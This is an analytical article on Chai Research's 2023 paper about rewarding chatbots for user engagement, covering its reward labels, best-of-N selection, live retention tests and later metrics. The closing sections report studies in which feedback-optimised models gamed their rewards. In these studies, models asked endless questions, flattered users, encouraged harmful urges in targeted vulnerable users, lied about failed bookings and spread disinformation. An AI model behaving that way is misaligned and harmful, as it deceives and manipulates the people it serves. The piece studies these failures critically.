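# Chai Research's 2023 paper on rewarding chatbots for user engagement

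## How Chai turned user behaviour into a reward

Chai is a mobile app on which people chat with characters such as friends, mentors, romantic partners and playground bullies. Users create the characters, and a large language model, a program that generates text one word-fragment at a time, writes their replies. The company behind the app, Chai Research (also known as Chai AI), began in Cambridge, England, in 2021 and later moved to Palo Alto, California. In March 2023 it posted *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, in which Irvine, Boubert and colleagues described training a second model to predict which replies would keep a user talking, and using its predictions to choose what the chatbot sent. They reported that in live tests, conversations got longer and more new users were still active a month later.

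The paper has fourteen authors, including Chai's founder, William Beauchamp. Two also belonged to the Machine Intelligence Laboratory at the University of Cambridge, and two to the firm Seamless Capital. Irvine and colleagues submitted the paper on 10 March 2023 and revised it on 30 March. The revised version is still rough, with an "X" in place of a few numbers.

Beauchamp came to chatbots from algorithmic trading. By his account in the Latent Space podcast interview *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, Chai at first invited programmers to submit bots, and he wrote several himself. Nobody wanted the news bot or the recipe bot. Then his sister wrote a therapist bot, and the next day he found twenty people on the app, spending an average of twenty minutes each. Later the company let users make their own bots on top of GPT-J, an open language model with six billion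 parameters, by writing a prompt and choosing a name and a picture. The app then grew, and CHAI put its daily users at 2 million in 2025. In a 2026 press release, Chai AI reported annual revenue of over $100 million and a staff of around 15.

### Replacing the paid annotator

Irvine and colleagues start from the premise that engagement and entertainment are the "critical property to optimise for social chatbots". Engagement means how much and how often people use the chatbot. They reason, plausibly, that a user who finds the replies captivating will talk for longer and is more likely to come back. But their method also depends on the reverse inference, that long conversations indicate captivated users, which they assume without testing.

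Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to steer a language model towards replies that people like. A company pays people to rank several replies to the same message. Engineers use the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score. They then adjust the chatbot's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it produces high-scoring replies more often. OpenAI's InstructGPT made this method popular in 2022.

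Chai kept the reward model and dropped the paid rankings. Contractors have to rank tens of thousands of replies for each system, which is slow and expensive, and Irvine and colleagues add that engagement is hard for an annotator to judge. In a blog post on its reward modelling, Chai Research more bluntly calls manual labels for this purpose "inaccurate and biased". The criticism has some merit, because a contractor reading a fragment of someone else's role-play can judge the grammar, but whether it was gripping depends on the person who was playing. Those people were already on Chai's app, sending another message or pressing the retry button, which asks the chatbot for a new reply. The company derived its training labels from these actions, and Irvine and colleagues call them pseudo-labels because no annotator assigns them.

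To judge a whole version of the chatbot, Chai's main target is day-30 retention, the share of new users who are active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. Measuring it takes a month, and the same users have to stay with the same version throughout. So the company also uses a quick proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one it cares about. This is mean conversation length, or MCL. If D is a set of conversations and |C| is the number of turns in conversation C (one turn being a user message and the chatbot's reply), then

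MCL(D) = (1/|D|) × Σ |C|, with the sum running over every C in D.

An appendix changes this definition by averaging only over conversations of at most 100 messages. The limit is meant to keep a few very long conversations from dominating the average. Of 531,044 conversations on Chai on 25 October 2022, half had ten messages or fewer and 1.2% had more than 500. Irvine and colleagues attribute the problem to the undefined variance of a power law with a slope of −1.8. That is not quite the right reason, because a sample average can converge without a finite variance, but their concern is still valid because the mean itself is infinite at that slope. One side effect of the limit is that a chat that grows from 90 messages to 110 drops out of the average instead of raising it.

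### Labelling a reply

The method has three stages, modelled on InstructGPT: fine-tuning a chatbot, training a reward model, and using the reward model to pick replies. The chatbot was GPT-J, fine-tuned on novels and other literature to predict the next word. Irvine and colleagues found that training on standard dialogue datasets produced bland replies.

For the reward model Chai mostly used GPT-2, an older and smaller OpenAI model, in sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Engineers added a classification head, a small final layer that turns the model's internal state into a score. The input is the recent conversation (in the later versions, the last 256 tokens, or word-fragments) together with the reply in question. The output is an estimate of the probability that the reply would earn a good label:

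R(rᵢ) = P(yᵢ = 1 | rᵢ, u₁…uᵢ, r₁…rᵢ₋₁)

Here u₁…uᵢ are the user's messages so far, r₁…rᵢ₋₁ are the chatbot's earlier replies, and yᵢ is the label of reply i, 1 for good and 0 for bad. According to the page that accompanies the largest version, *gpt2 xl retry and continue 12m reward model*, Chai Research trained it on two passes through 12 million labelled replies. The loss was −log R for replies labelled 1 and −log(1 − R) for those labelled 0, which penalised confident mistakes most heavily.

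What the reward model learns therefore depends on where the labels come from. Irvine and colleagues tried several sources.

The continuation label marks a reply as good if the user went on to send at least K further messages. In a conversation of T turns, T − i user messages follow reply i, so

yᵢ = 1 if i ≤ T − K, and yᵢ = 0 if i > T − K.

The formula in the paper is slightly different and contains a slip. It gives a 1 to replies 1 through T − K + 1 and a 0 to replies T − K + 1 through T, so reply T − K + 1 gets both labels. (It also writes N for T, although N is the number of candidate replies elsewhere in the paper.) Reply T − K + 1 should get a 0, because Irvine and colleagues define K as the number of user messages that must follow a reply for it to count as engaging, and only K − 1 messages follow this one. This also matches their labels for K = 1, where only the last reply gets a 0.

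The retry label is 0 if the user asked for a replacement reply and 1 otherwise. A star-rating label is 1 if the user gave the reply at least a set number of stars out of four. Only this label uses an explicit judgement, and few replies have one because the app asks for a rating on about 5% of them. The combined label, which the paper calls "both", is 1 only if the user sent at least two further messages and did not retry the reply.

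Take a conversation of six turns in which the user retried the third reply, and set K = 2.

| Reply | User messages that followed | Retried | Continuation label | Retry label | Combined label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Reply 5 is the boundary case. Reply 3 shows why one might want the combined label. The user rejected it, but it counts as good under the continuation label because the conversation carried on after the retry. The zeros at the bottom are cruder, because replies 5 and 6 get them whether the user was bored or had reached her bus stop. A reply that brought the story to a satisfying end would also get a zero. A large dataset averages out some of this noise, but it doesn't remove the penalty on endings, which falls on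 every reply of that type.

### Choosing among candidates

In the last stage the chatbot generates N candidate replies to the user's message, the reward model scores each one, and the app sends the winner. In symbols, with S as the set of candidates,

S = {rᵢ¹, rᵢ², …, rᵢᴺ} and rᵢ = argmax R(r) over r in S.

Suppose a user asks a pirate captain where the ship is heading, and the chatbot generates four candidate replies (N = 4). The first names an island and scores 0.58. The second names the island and asks whether the user trusts the first mate, and scores 0.74. The third describes a storm on the horizon and scores 0.69. The fourth is a shrug and scores 0.41. The user sees only the second reply, which has the highest score. These scores are invented, but the procedure is the one in the paper. Only the order of the scores matters, so the storm reply would also have lost with a score of 0.73.

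Irvine and colleagues chose N = 4 for most of their tests as a compromise between quality, cost and delay, since generating twice as many candidates costs twice as much. Beauchamp told Latent Space that Chai does not show replies word by word because the reward model needs complete replies to compare. By then, the company was generating 16 candidates for each message.

Best-of-N selection doesn't change the chatbot's weights, so switching off the reward model restores the original chatbot. Irvine and colleagues present the technique as a first step towards PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that would change the weights, and Chai has since moved in that direction. Simplify's *Chai Research*, a company profile on a jobs site, summarises a 2026 announcement in which Chai credited a further gain in day-30 retention to reinforcement learning.

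Since every candidate comes from the unaltered chatbot, there is a limit to how far selection can shift what users receive. The standard measure of such a shift is the KL divergence. For each reply that selection sends, take the logarithm of how many times likelier selection made it, and average over the replies sent. Zero means no change, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the shift is at most

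log N − (N − 1)/N

which comes to about 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 1.84 for N = 16. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound.

The expression follows from ranking all possible replies by score and giving each a position u between 0 and 1, so that an ordinary reply is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of N replies then lands at u with density N·uᴺ⁻¹, and the average of log(N·uᴺ⁻¹) under that density is log N − (N − 1)/N. Earlier papers treated this value as exact. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is close to exact when every individual reply is improbable, so that the same one rarely appears twice among the candidates, and that it can otherwise be far too high. For example, a chatbot with only two possible replies, equally likely, cannot shift by more than log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N gets.

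No reply can become more than N times as likely as it was, so with four candidates a reply the chatbot would have written once in a thousand times can reach a user at most four times in a thousand. The selected reply will outscore a single fresh one under the reward model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 80% for N = 4. Both limits apply to one reply in a given context, but the shifts add up over a conversation. For the eleven or so chatbot replies that Chai Research gives as typical, the bound on the total shift for N = 4 is about 7 nats, all of it towards replies the reward model scores highly.

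### The data, and what Chai released

The paper's dataset contains 50 million partial conversations. Each one ends with a chatbot reply and is labelled with the turn number, the number of user messages that followed, whether the user retried, and any star rating. A full conversation appears once for every chatbot reply in it, so the rows overlap heavily. At eleven replies per conversation, the dataset would cover roughly four or five million full conversations.

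According to the blog post, Chai was then serving over 70 million replies a day. Each day, users retried about 14 million of them (20%), edited 2.1 million (3%) and rated 700,000 (1%), and around 6 million conversations ended. The paper does not use edits, which Chai Research takes as a sign that the user is very frustrated, having usually retried several times already. The company sampled a larger dataset of 170 million rows from these signals, across different dates and chatbot models. It tried training a separate reward model for each signal and adding up the scores, found no significant gain over one model trained on a joint label, and kept the single model because it was simpler to run.

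Irvine and colleagues state that they publicly release all the anonymised conversations and pseudo-labels behind the paper, along with models and code. Chai uploaded the smallest model, ChaiML's *gpt2_base_retry_and_continue_12m_reward_model* (2023), to the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 3 February 2023, five weeks before the paper appeared. Larger versions are also available there. On the code-sharing site GitHub, Chai Research has a repository, lmgym, for training reward models and for PPO.

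The conversations used to train the reward models do not appear to be public. Hugging Face's entry for *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* links to five models but no dataset. The page for the largest reward model lists a dataset of over 50 million rows as its training source, but a search found no public copy. The search did find Chai AI's *20231012_chai_prize_reward_model_data* (2023), which has 49,600 rows, about a thousandth as many, and dates from seven months after the paper. Chai may have published the full dataset and withdrawn it, or never published it. Without it, outsiders can run the reward models but cannot check the labels or retrain on them.

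Chai Research trained its largest reward model only on what users did in the app. The model's page carries a warning that the company did not optimise it for the usual aims of a reward model, listed there as "harmfulness, truthfulness and helpfulness".

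## What the live tests on Chai's users found

Chai tested its reward models on users of its app, using two designs. In the quicker one, Irvine and colleagues drew groups at random from new and existing users. One group got the chatbot without a reward model, and the others got the same chatbot with one. The researchers compared mean conversation length (MCL) over the next twelve hours, and continued the test if a group had fewer than 20,000 conversations by then. In the slower design, they included only new users, at least 10,000 per group, and recorded who used the app on each of the next thirty days.

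Because the app and its users changed during the year, Irvine and colleagues report every result as a percentage gain over the group without a reward model in the same test. The ± figures below are one standard error.

### What made conversations longer

More training data gave the largest gains. Chai trained GPT-2 small, the version with 124 million parameters, on between 62,000 and 48 million rows. Each doubling of the data added roughly the same amount to the gain, and the fitted line is

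MCL gain (%) = 11.44 × log₁₀(rows) − 50.3, plus 14.0 with tuned settings.

The tuned settings used a longer stretch of conversation as input and labeled a conversation as continuing only if the user sent two more messages, instead of one. The base-10 logarithm of 24 million rows is 7.38, so the formula gives 84.4 − 50.3 + 14.0, a gain of about 48%. Ten times as much data adds 11.4 percentage points.

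The 14-point step is less certain than the slope. Chai used the tuned settings only with datasets of 6 million rows or more, and tested these in a separate A/B test from the smaller ones, so the step also includes the effect of any other differences between the tests. When Chai varied only the input length, increasing it from 128 to 256 tokens added 2.7 ± 1.3 points, and increasing it further to 512 added nothing.

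Enlarging the reward model helped less than adding training data. With 12 million rows and the combined label, the gain was 28.0% for the 124-million-parameter model, 29.7% at 355 million, 33.0% at 774 million and 32.8% at 1.5 billion, each ± 1.3. The gain rose by about 5 points for every tenfold increase in model size, less than half the rise from a tenfold increase in data.

Generating more candidate replies also raised MCL. Going from four candidates to eight added 6.5 ± 1.4 points, and going from eight to sixteen added 6.9 ± 1.3. But more candidates take more computing and delay the reply. To measure the effect of delay, Chai deliberately slowed down the chatbot. One extra second cut MCL by 3.0%, and two seconds cut it by 6.1%. Each additional candidate took about 26 milliseconds, which works out to a loss of 0.078 points. Doubling from N to 2N candidates therefore loses 0.078 × N points,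 which cancels the 6.7-point gain from doubling when N is around 86. Chai Research writes that the delay made it infeasible to test even 32 candidates, although at 26 milliseconds each they would take only 0.7 seconds longer than four. Presumably the delay grew by more than 26 milliseconds per candidate.

Star ratings were weak labels by this measure. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so a rating carries little information unless it is low. Reward models that predicted at least two stars and at least three stars raised MCL by 8.7% and 9.8% (± 2.6), respectively, while one that predicted four stars raised it by 1.2 ± 2.5%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

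Chai also tried a reward model on Pygmalion, another fine-tuned version of GPT-J. Pygmalion alone had an MCL 16.4% above that of Chai's own chatbot. Adding the reward model raised the MCL of Chai's chatbot by 36.9% and took Pygmalion's to 54.3% above the same baseline. That is a gain of about 33% over Pygmalion alone, so most of the benefit carried over even though the reward model had not been tuned to choose among Pygmalion's replies.

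This last test also gives a sense of how repeatable the results are. It used the small reward model from the size comparison on the same chatbot, but the gain was 36.9 ± 2.9%, compared with 28.0 ± 1.3% in the earlier test. The standard errors cover chance differences between groups within one test, but the effect itself evidently also changed between tests, by more than many of the differences Chai was trying to measure.

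Outside the A/B tests, Chai briefly used PPO, the algorithm that changes the chatbot's weights, with a reward model that predicted only whether the user would send one more message. People usually answer a question, so the reward favoured a chatbot that only asked questions. This is an example of feedback gaming, in which a model learns to get good feedback in ways that do not serve the user. Irvine and colleagues report that requiring two further messages was enough to stop it, and Chai made that the default. Requiring four did no better on MCL (−1.6 ± 1.2 points).

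### Longer conversations and returning users

These results all concern MCL, which Chai uses as a quick stand-in for retention. The paper's most informative experiment measured both. For thirty days, Chai gave separate groups of new users either no reward model or one of three small reward models, each of which predicted a different label.

| Label | Change in MCL | Change in retry rate | Change in day-30 retention |
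|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1 ± 4.4% |
| Retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7 ± 4.5% |
| Combined | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3 ± 4.5% |

If Chai had chosen a label by MCL, it would have picked the continuation label, which brought back the fewest users of the three. The retry label barely increased MCL but had twice the continuation label's effect on retention.

Irvine and colleagues write that they ran a retention test only when a reward model beat the previous best on mean conversation length (MCL). The retry label did not meet that condition. In an earlier twelve-hour test with larger reward models and 12 million rows, it had raised MCL by 20.6%, compared with 50.9% for the continuation label. They made an exception and tested it for thirty days to see whether it improved retention in some way that MCL did not capture. It did, and the test produced Chai's best result.

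It is fairly safe to conclude that the continuation label was not the best for retention. Treating the errors as independent, the retry label beat it by 12.6 ± 6.3 points, or two standard errors, and the combined label beat it by 18.2 ± 6.3, nearly three. The real errors are somewhat smaller because all three groups share a baseline. It is much less safe to conclude that adding the continuation label to the retry label helped, since the difference between the combined and retry labels, 5.6 ± 6.4 points, could easily be chance. These conclusions all rest on one experiment. All three labels raised both measures, so MCL correctly indicated that using a reward model was better than using none, but it failed as a way to choose between reward models, which is what Chai needed it for.

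Irvine and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The retry rate fell by about as much in all three groups, which does not fit the idea that people came back because they had fewer bad replies to retry. Perhaps the continuation label favours replies that are hard to leave unanswered, such as the questions in the PPO trial, and these lengthen the current chat without giving users a reason to return later. Higher retention may also lower MCL, because a chatbot that keeps casual users on the app for a month also keeps their short conversations in the average.

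The reversal casts doubt on other results too. Chai dropped star ratings as a main label because their MCL gains were small, but those gains were more than twice the retry label's in the thirty-day test. The effect of star ratings on retention is unknown. So are the effects of the larger reward models and the extra candidates, for which Irvine and colleagues report only MCL.

The retention gains grew over the month, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of days. This pattern points to a power law in the share of users who stay, though Irvine and colleagues took it as a sign of exponential decay. If the share still active on day D is proportional to D⁻ᵇ, with a smaller b for the better chatbot, the ratio between two groups' shares rises with log D. Under exponential decay, the logarithm of that ratio would rise with D itself. Chai's next paper on the subject used a power law.

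### The claim in the abstract

The retention gain of over 30% came from the combined label in the thirty-day test, where MCL rose by 16.8%. In their abstract, Irvine and colleagues wrongly present it as the result of an MCL gain of up to 70%.

The source of the 70% figure is harder to identify, because no result in the text is that high. The largest is the 54.3% for Pygmalion, part of which is due to the different chatbot. The most likely source is the test of sixteen candidates, which appears in a chart whose axis runs to 70%. Using sixteen candidates instead of four added about 13 points to the gain, and the best gains with four were around 50%, so a figure in the high sixties is plausible. But Irvine and colleagues report no retention for sixteen candidates, and MCL does not convert into retention at a fixed rate. A 23.6% gain in MCL came with a 12.1% gain in retention, while a 3.6% gain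 in MCL came with a 24.7% gain in retention.

The 30% is also a relative gain, and the paper doesn't include the baseline retention. If 1,000 of 10,000 new users (10%) were still active on day 30 without a reward model, the combined label would raise that to about 1,300, or three more per hundred new users. If the baseline were 3%, the same gain would raise 300 users to 390, less than one more per hundred. The error bars suggest a baseline of around 12% if each group had exactly 10,000 users and the errors are ordinary sampling errors on day 30. With larger groups, the baseline would have been lower.

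Chai Research counts a user as retained on day 30 if they send at least one message that day. Retention therefore cannot distinguish someone who chats for a minute from someone who chats all evening. Mean conversation length (MCL) might have captured that difference, but Chai had to truncate long conversations to make the average usable.

### The conversations that the average leaves out

On the day that Irvine and colleagues examined, in October 2022, 0.1% of conversations had more than 5,000 messages. Under the power law with which they describe this long tail, the number of conversations of length L falls in proportion to L⁻¹·⁸. To get the mean, one multiplies each length by its frequency and adds up:

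Σ L × L⁻¹·⁸ = Σ L⁻⁰·⁸

This sum grows without limit as one includes longer conversations, roughly as the fifth root of the longest conversation's length. The mean is finite only if the slope is steeper than −2, and the variance is finite only if the slope is steeper than −3.

Real conversations are finite, and the tail may be slightly thinner than Chai suggests. About 1.2% of conversations run longer than 500 messages and 0.1% run longer than 5,000. That is a twelvefold drop, while a slope of −1.8 would give a sixfold drop. A twelvefold drop implies a slope of about −2.1, though rounding in the percentages leaves room for −1.9. At any of these slopes, a few very long conversations can greatly change the average of a twelve-hour test, so Chai had good reason to address them.

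Leaving out every conversation of more than 100 messages removes a large amount of data. The percentages in the appendix imply that the longest 1.2% of that day's conversations, about 6,400, contained at least 5.6 million messages, while the shorter half, about 266,000, contained at most 2.7 million. Counting every long conversation as 100 messages would also have given a stable average while still including these users.

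They are an unusual group. People who did not pay for the app could send at most 70 messages a day, and the distribution has a spike at 70 where they ran out. Conversations over 100 messages thus came from subscribers or from chats that went on for days. These are the customers who matter most to the company's income, and also the ones for whom an outsider would most like to know what the reward model did. (The daily limit distorts the training labels as well. If a free user reached it in the middle of a gripping scene and did not return to that chat, the continuation label would mark the last replies as bad.)

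Irvine and colleagues measured how long people talked, how often they retried, how they rated replies and whether they came back. They don't report whether users were better or worse off as a result, or how the content of the replies changed, apart from the remark about questions.

### Chai's later tests

Chai Research dates the launch of best-of-four selection to March 2023, the month of the paper, and best-of-eight to December. By then it was also mixing chatbots. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that picks one of three models at random to write each reply. Each model receives the whole conversation, including the others' replies, so their styles influence one another. The three were Pygmalion and a Chai model, each with 6 billion parameters, and Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion. In thirty-day tests on Chai's users, the blend beat each of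 the three models on both retention and time spent. On both measures it also beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which Lu and colleagues say has 175 billion parameters.

This is a weaker test of blending against size than it appears. Chai had fine-tuned the three small models on conversations and gave each a reward model to select its replies. Lu and colleagues describe neither step for GPT-3.5, which was available only through OpenAI's interface. Part of the blend's lead may therefore come from the method of the 2023 paper. Lu and colleagues also report some details inconsistently. They give the group size as at least 10,000 users in the text but 5,000 in a caption, and they assign the same results to day 20 in one place and day 30 in another. They estimate that Vicuna, which started with lower retention but lost users more slowly, would need about a year to catch up with the blend. The fitted values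 in their table imply about 32 days if the logarithms are to base 10. Rounding could extend this to seven months, but not to a year.

The more important change was to the goal. The 2023 paper aimed to improve retention and used MCL as a proxy for it, while Lu and colleagues make time spent their main objective. They call retention a useful industry metric that may not match "the metrics that are of true interest". Their formula divides the number of people active at a given moment by the number assigned to that chatbot, including those who have left, so it rises when more people stay and when they stay longer. This fixes a weakness of retention. Unlike the capped MCL, it also counts the heaviest users, so the company's score rises with every additional hour they spend.

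A white paper by Chai Research (2024) from the same month names screen time as the company's "north-star metric". It reports that Chai's own models raised day-30 engagement by 20% over GPT-3.5, and that a combination of models submitted by outside developers raised it by a further 40%. Together, these amount to a 68% gain. Because screen time is noisy and also affected by changes in the app's design, the company broke it down into signals it could measure for each message: retries, star ratings and the length of the conversation that followed. The 2023 paper used the same signals as labels, but as proxies for a different goal. By November 2025, according to Chai Research's timeline, the stated aim of its training research was to increase revenue and screen time.

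Beauchamp told Latent Space in January 2025 that waiting thirty days for a retention result was "insanely slow", and that Chai had cut the test loop to about three hours. Users choose the better of two replies from different models. After about 5,000 replies, a model gets an Elo score, a rating from chess that turns wins and losses against other models into a single number. He said Chai had gone from trying about three models a week to at least a hundred.

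Asking users to choose between two replies has an advantage over the older labels, because users judge the replies directly and nobody has to interpret their behaviour. But each choice covers a single moment in a conversation, and is an even less direct measure of day-30 retention than a twelve-hour average. Beauchamp called Elo "a fantastic north star" and in the same answer gave an example of how it can mislead. He said users find it funny when the AI swears, so he could make any model 20% funnier just by training it to swear.

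## Experiments on models trained to please or hold users

Critics of rewarding engagement argue that because the reward measures only whether people keep using the chatbot, training favours whatever keeps them there, regardless of why they stay. People may value the replies or merely find them hard to leave unanswered. Chai's trial of a chatbot that only asked questions suggests that a chatbot can gain some continued use without doing its users any good, but how much remains an open question.

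Suppose a user writes that she has an early shift and is going to bed. One candidate reply wishes her goodnight, and another asks whether she is still upset about the argument with her sister. Under Chai's usual label, the reward model estimates the chance that she will send at least two more messages, say 0.06 after the farewell and 0.38 after the question, so the app sends the question. Adding the retry label makes no difference, because she has no reason to reject either reply. The question gets the same score whether she wanted to talk about her sister or just loses an hour's sleep.

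Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidate replies can make an occasional behavior common. If each candidate reply to a goodnight has a 20% chance of being a question, and questions always outscore farewells, the user gets a question whenever at least one candidate is a question. That happens 59% of the time with four candidates (1 − 0.8⁴) and 97% of the time with the sixteen that Chai later used.

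The reward model learns from the next few messages, not from whether users are still there on day 30. If a chatbot keeps people up at night and they leave within the month because of it, a company that cares about retention has a reason to avoid this. But the company would have to notice the problem in a retention test and change the reward model's training label.

### Choosing replies by whether users answer

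The experiment closest to Chai's used Meta's BlenderBot. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) worked with 3.1 million replies that the chatbot had sent to members of the public. They trained classifiers to predict various user reactions and, like Chai, used the classifiers' scores only to choose among candidate replies, 20 at a time. One of their labels marked a reply as good if the user answered it at all, which is Chai's continuation label with K = 1. Another required a joyful-sounding answer of at least five words.

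| Basis for choosing the reply | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeking information | Annotators' net preference over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% | n/a |
| Chatbot's own probability | 16.0% | 7.0% | 43.0% | +3.0 |
| User will answer | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% | −1.0 |
| User will answer joyfully | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% | +9.5 |

Choosing replies that people would answer made the chatbot more controversial, and annotators liked the result no better than the baseline. Pang and colleagues suggest that provoking people is a way to get one more message out of them. But with 200 replies per method, the rise in controversial replies from 17% to 24.5% has a standard error of about 4 points, so it is suggestive at best. The rise in unfriendliness could easily be chance. The gap between the two labels, 24.5% against 8.5%, is much too large to be chance. Most of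 the increase in information-seeking also appeared when the researchers simply picked the most probable candidate, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

Chai's default was K = 2, not 1. Pang and colleagues also tried labels with K from 2 to 10, but dropped them because their classifiers were right at most 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Chai had far more data than they did. It is therefore unknown whether K = 2 also favours provocation.

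### Training on hearts

Meta has also trained a chatbot on its users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give a reply a heart, as users do for about one reply in a thousand. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a different weight on the predicted hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

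The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 16%. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one sample, a chatbot trained this way answered a greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting. People often give a heart to close a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one, and training made such replies more common.

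This chatbot would have let the user in the example go to bed. Like Chai's question-asking chatbot, it gamed its feedback, but in the opposite direction because its reward came from a different signal. Results from training chatbots to win approval may therefore not predict what happens when they are trained to keep users talking.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

The most alarming results come from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), who trained a model on simulated user approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model already trained to avoid harmful replies. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by another language model, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth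 as thumbs-down. They then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only separate good and bad examples, where standard RLHF needs rankings, and used the updated model in the next round.

They used four settings:

- In the therapy setting, users described a problem such as gambling, drinking or violence, and liked replies that supported the urge.
- In the booking setting, the model tried to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see.
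- In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to do something risky, such as take up smoking. Those who did it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.
- In the political setting, users asked questions that revealed their views, and liked agreement.

Within a few rounds of training, the model was behaving harmfully in all four settings, and its behavior worsened as training continued. It told a pharmacist with a lottery addiction that her plan to take medicine from work and sell it was clever. When bookings failed, it claimed they had gone through or tried to talk the user out of the trip. It left out the risks of actions people were considering, and it agreed with extreme political opinions. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful under this training.

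Williams and colleagues designed the users in these settings to reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. Real booking tools do not always fail, and most people in therapy do not want encouragement to steal. We therefore cannot infer from the experiment how often real users would teach a chatbot to behave badly. Williams and colleagues then asked how many users designed this way it takes for a chatbot to learn the behaviour.

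In the therapy setting, the researchers made only some users "gameable", so that harmful replies could win their approval, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model received notes on each user, which described gameable users with traits such as being gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

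The notes made this fairly easy, so the researchers tried other clues in a population where half the users were gameable. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned even faster. When both groups started with identical messages, the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It still targeted gameable users, though not very accurately, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and 20% of those with the others.

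The obvious remedies did not work well. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, reduced the harm only slightly. Having GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations before each update often helped, but no version of this filter was reliably best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from making them instead. The filter's instructions had stated that users could not see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

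Standard tests would not have revealed the problem. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them, and one of toxic language. Scores often barely changed after training, and they did not change at all when 2% of users were gameable. Adding safety data improved the scores of models that still gave harmful advice in the therapy setting. A test built from general questions contains few of the cues that set off the behaviour, so a company would have to examine replies to the kinds of users the model was trained on to find it.

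### How much of this applies to Chai

Williams and colleagues cite Chai as a company that optimises for user feedback, and suggest a link to a real case of harm. But their results do not necessarily apply to Chai. Chai's users were real people, and most presumably did not reward encouragement to steal. Chai also labelled replies by whether users continued the conversation, and a user may well continue in order to argue with a reply she would never have given a thumbs-up.

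The largest difference is that Chai's 2023 system only selected among the original chatbot's replies, so behaviour that was nearly absent from that chatbot stayed rare. This was less of a safeguard than it would have been with a safety-trained Llama, because Chai had fine-tuned its chatbot on novels, in which characters often give each other terrible advice.

On the other hand, Chai's reward model takes the recent conversation as input, so it can favor one kind of reply for someone who sounds lonely and another for someone enjoying a pirate story. This gives it much less information about the user than the notes did in the therapy setting, but a short exchange was enough in the test with identical openings. Even a small group of users could supply many training examples. If 2% of Chai's users were unusually easy to keep engaged, and talked as much as everyone else, they would account for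 a million of the 50 million rows.

Irvine and colleagues also describe a plan to go beyond selection, a "data fly-wheel" in which Chai would use the latest conversations to fine-tune the chatbot and the reward model in turn. This could compound the effect of selection. Suppose the chatbot learns to imitate its own best-of-four replies perfectly, and the reward model stays the same. Picking the best of four replies from the new chatbot is then like picking the best of sixteen from the original, and after five rounds of selection it is like picking the best of 4⁵ = 1,024. A top-scoring reply that the original chatbot would have written once in a thousand times would then reach the user 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ = 64% of the time. Real fine-tuning is less exact, and Chai would be retraining the reward model as well, but the limit on a single round of selection still offers little reassurance about repeated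 rounds.

### Winning an audience and relieving loneliness

Two newer experiments use rewards closer to commercial success. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou had two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. An audience of 20 simulated people chose between two versions of each text, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on the winners. In one variant, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers instructed the models in the prompts to stay truthful.

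The audience preferred the trained models' texts, usually by a few percentage points. In the social media task, Qwen trained with comments won 57.5% of comparisons against the untrained version, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. El and Zou measured five kinds of harm in both models and found an increase in nine of the ten cases. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5% with the same training, although the posts also became more popular.

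The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by combining results from differently trained models. The 6.3% increase in sales (the simulated audience's choices, in percentage points above an even split) and the 14% rise in deceptive marketing come from two versions of Llama. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. In the sales task, Qwen's misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4% of pitches while its win rate hardly changed. Some of the harm may therefore come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the audience's preferences, and comparing trained models with untrained ones cannot separate the two effects. The gain in persuasiveness seems real, as human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales text in 520 of 925 comparisons.

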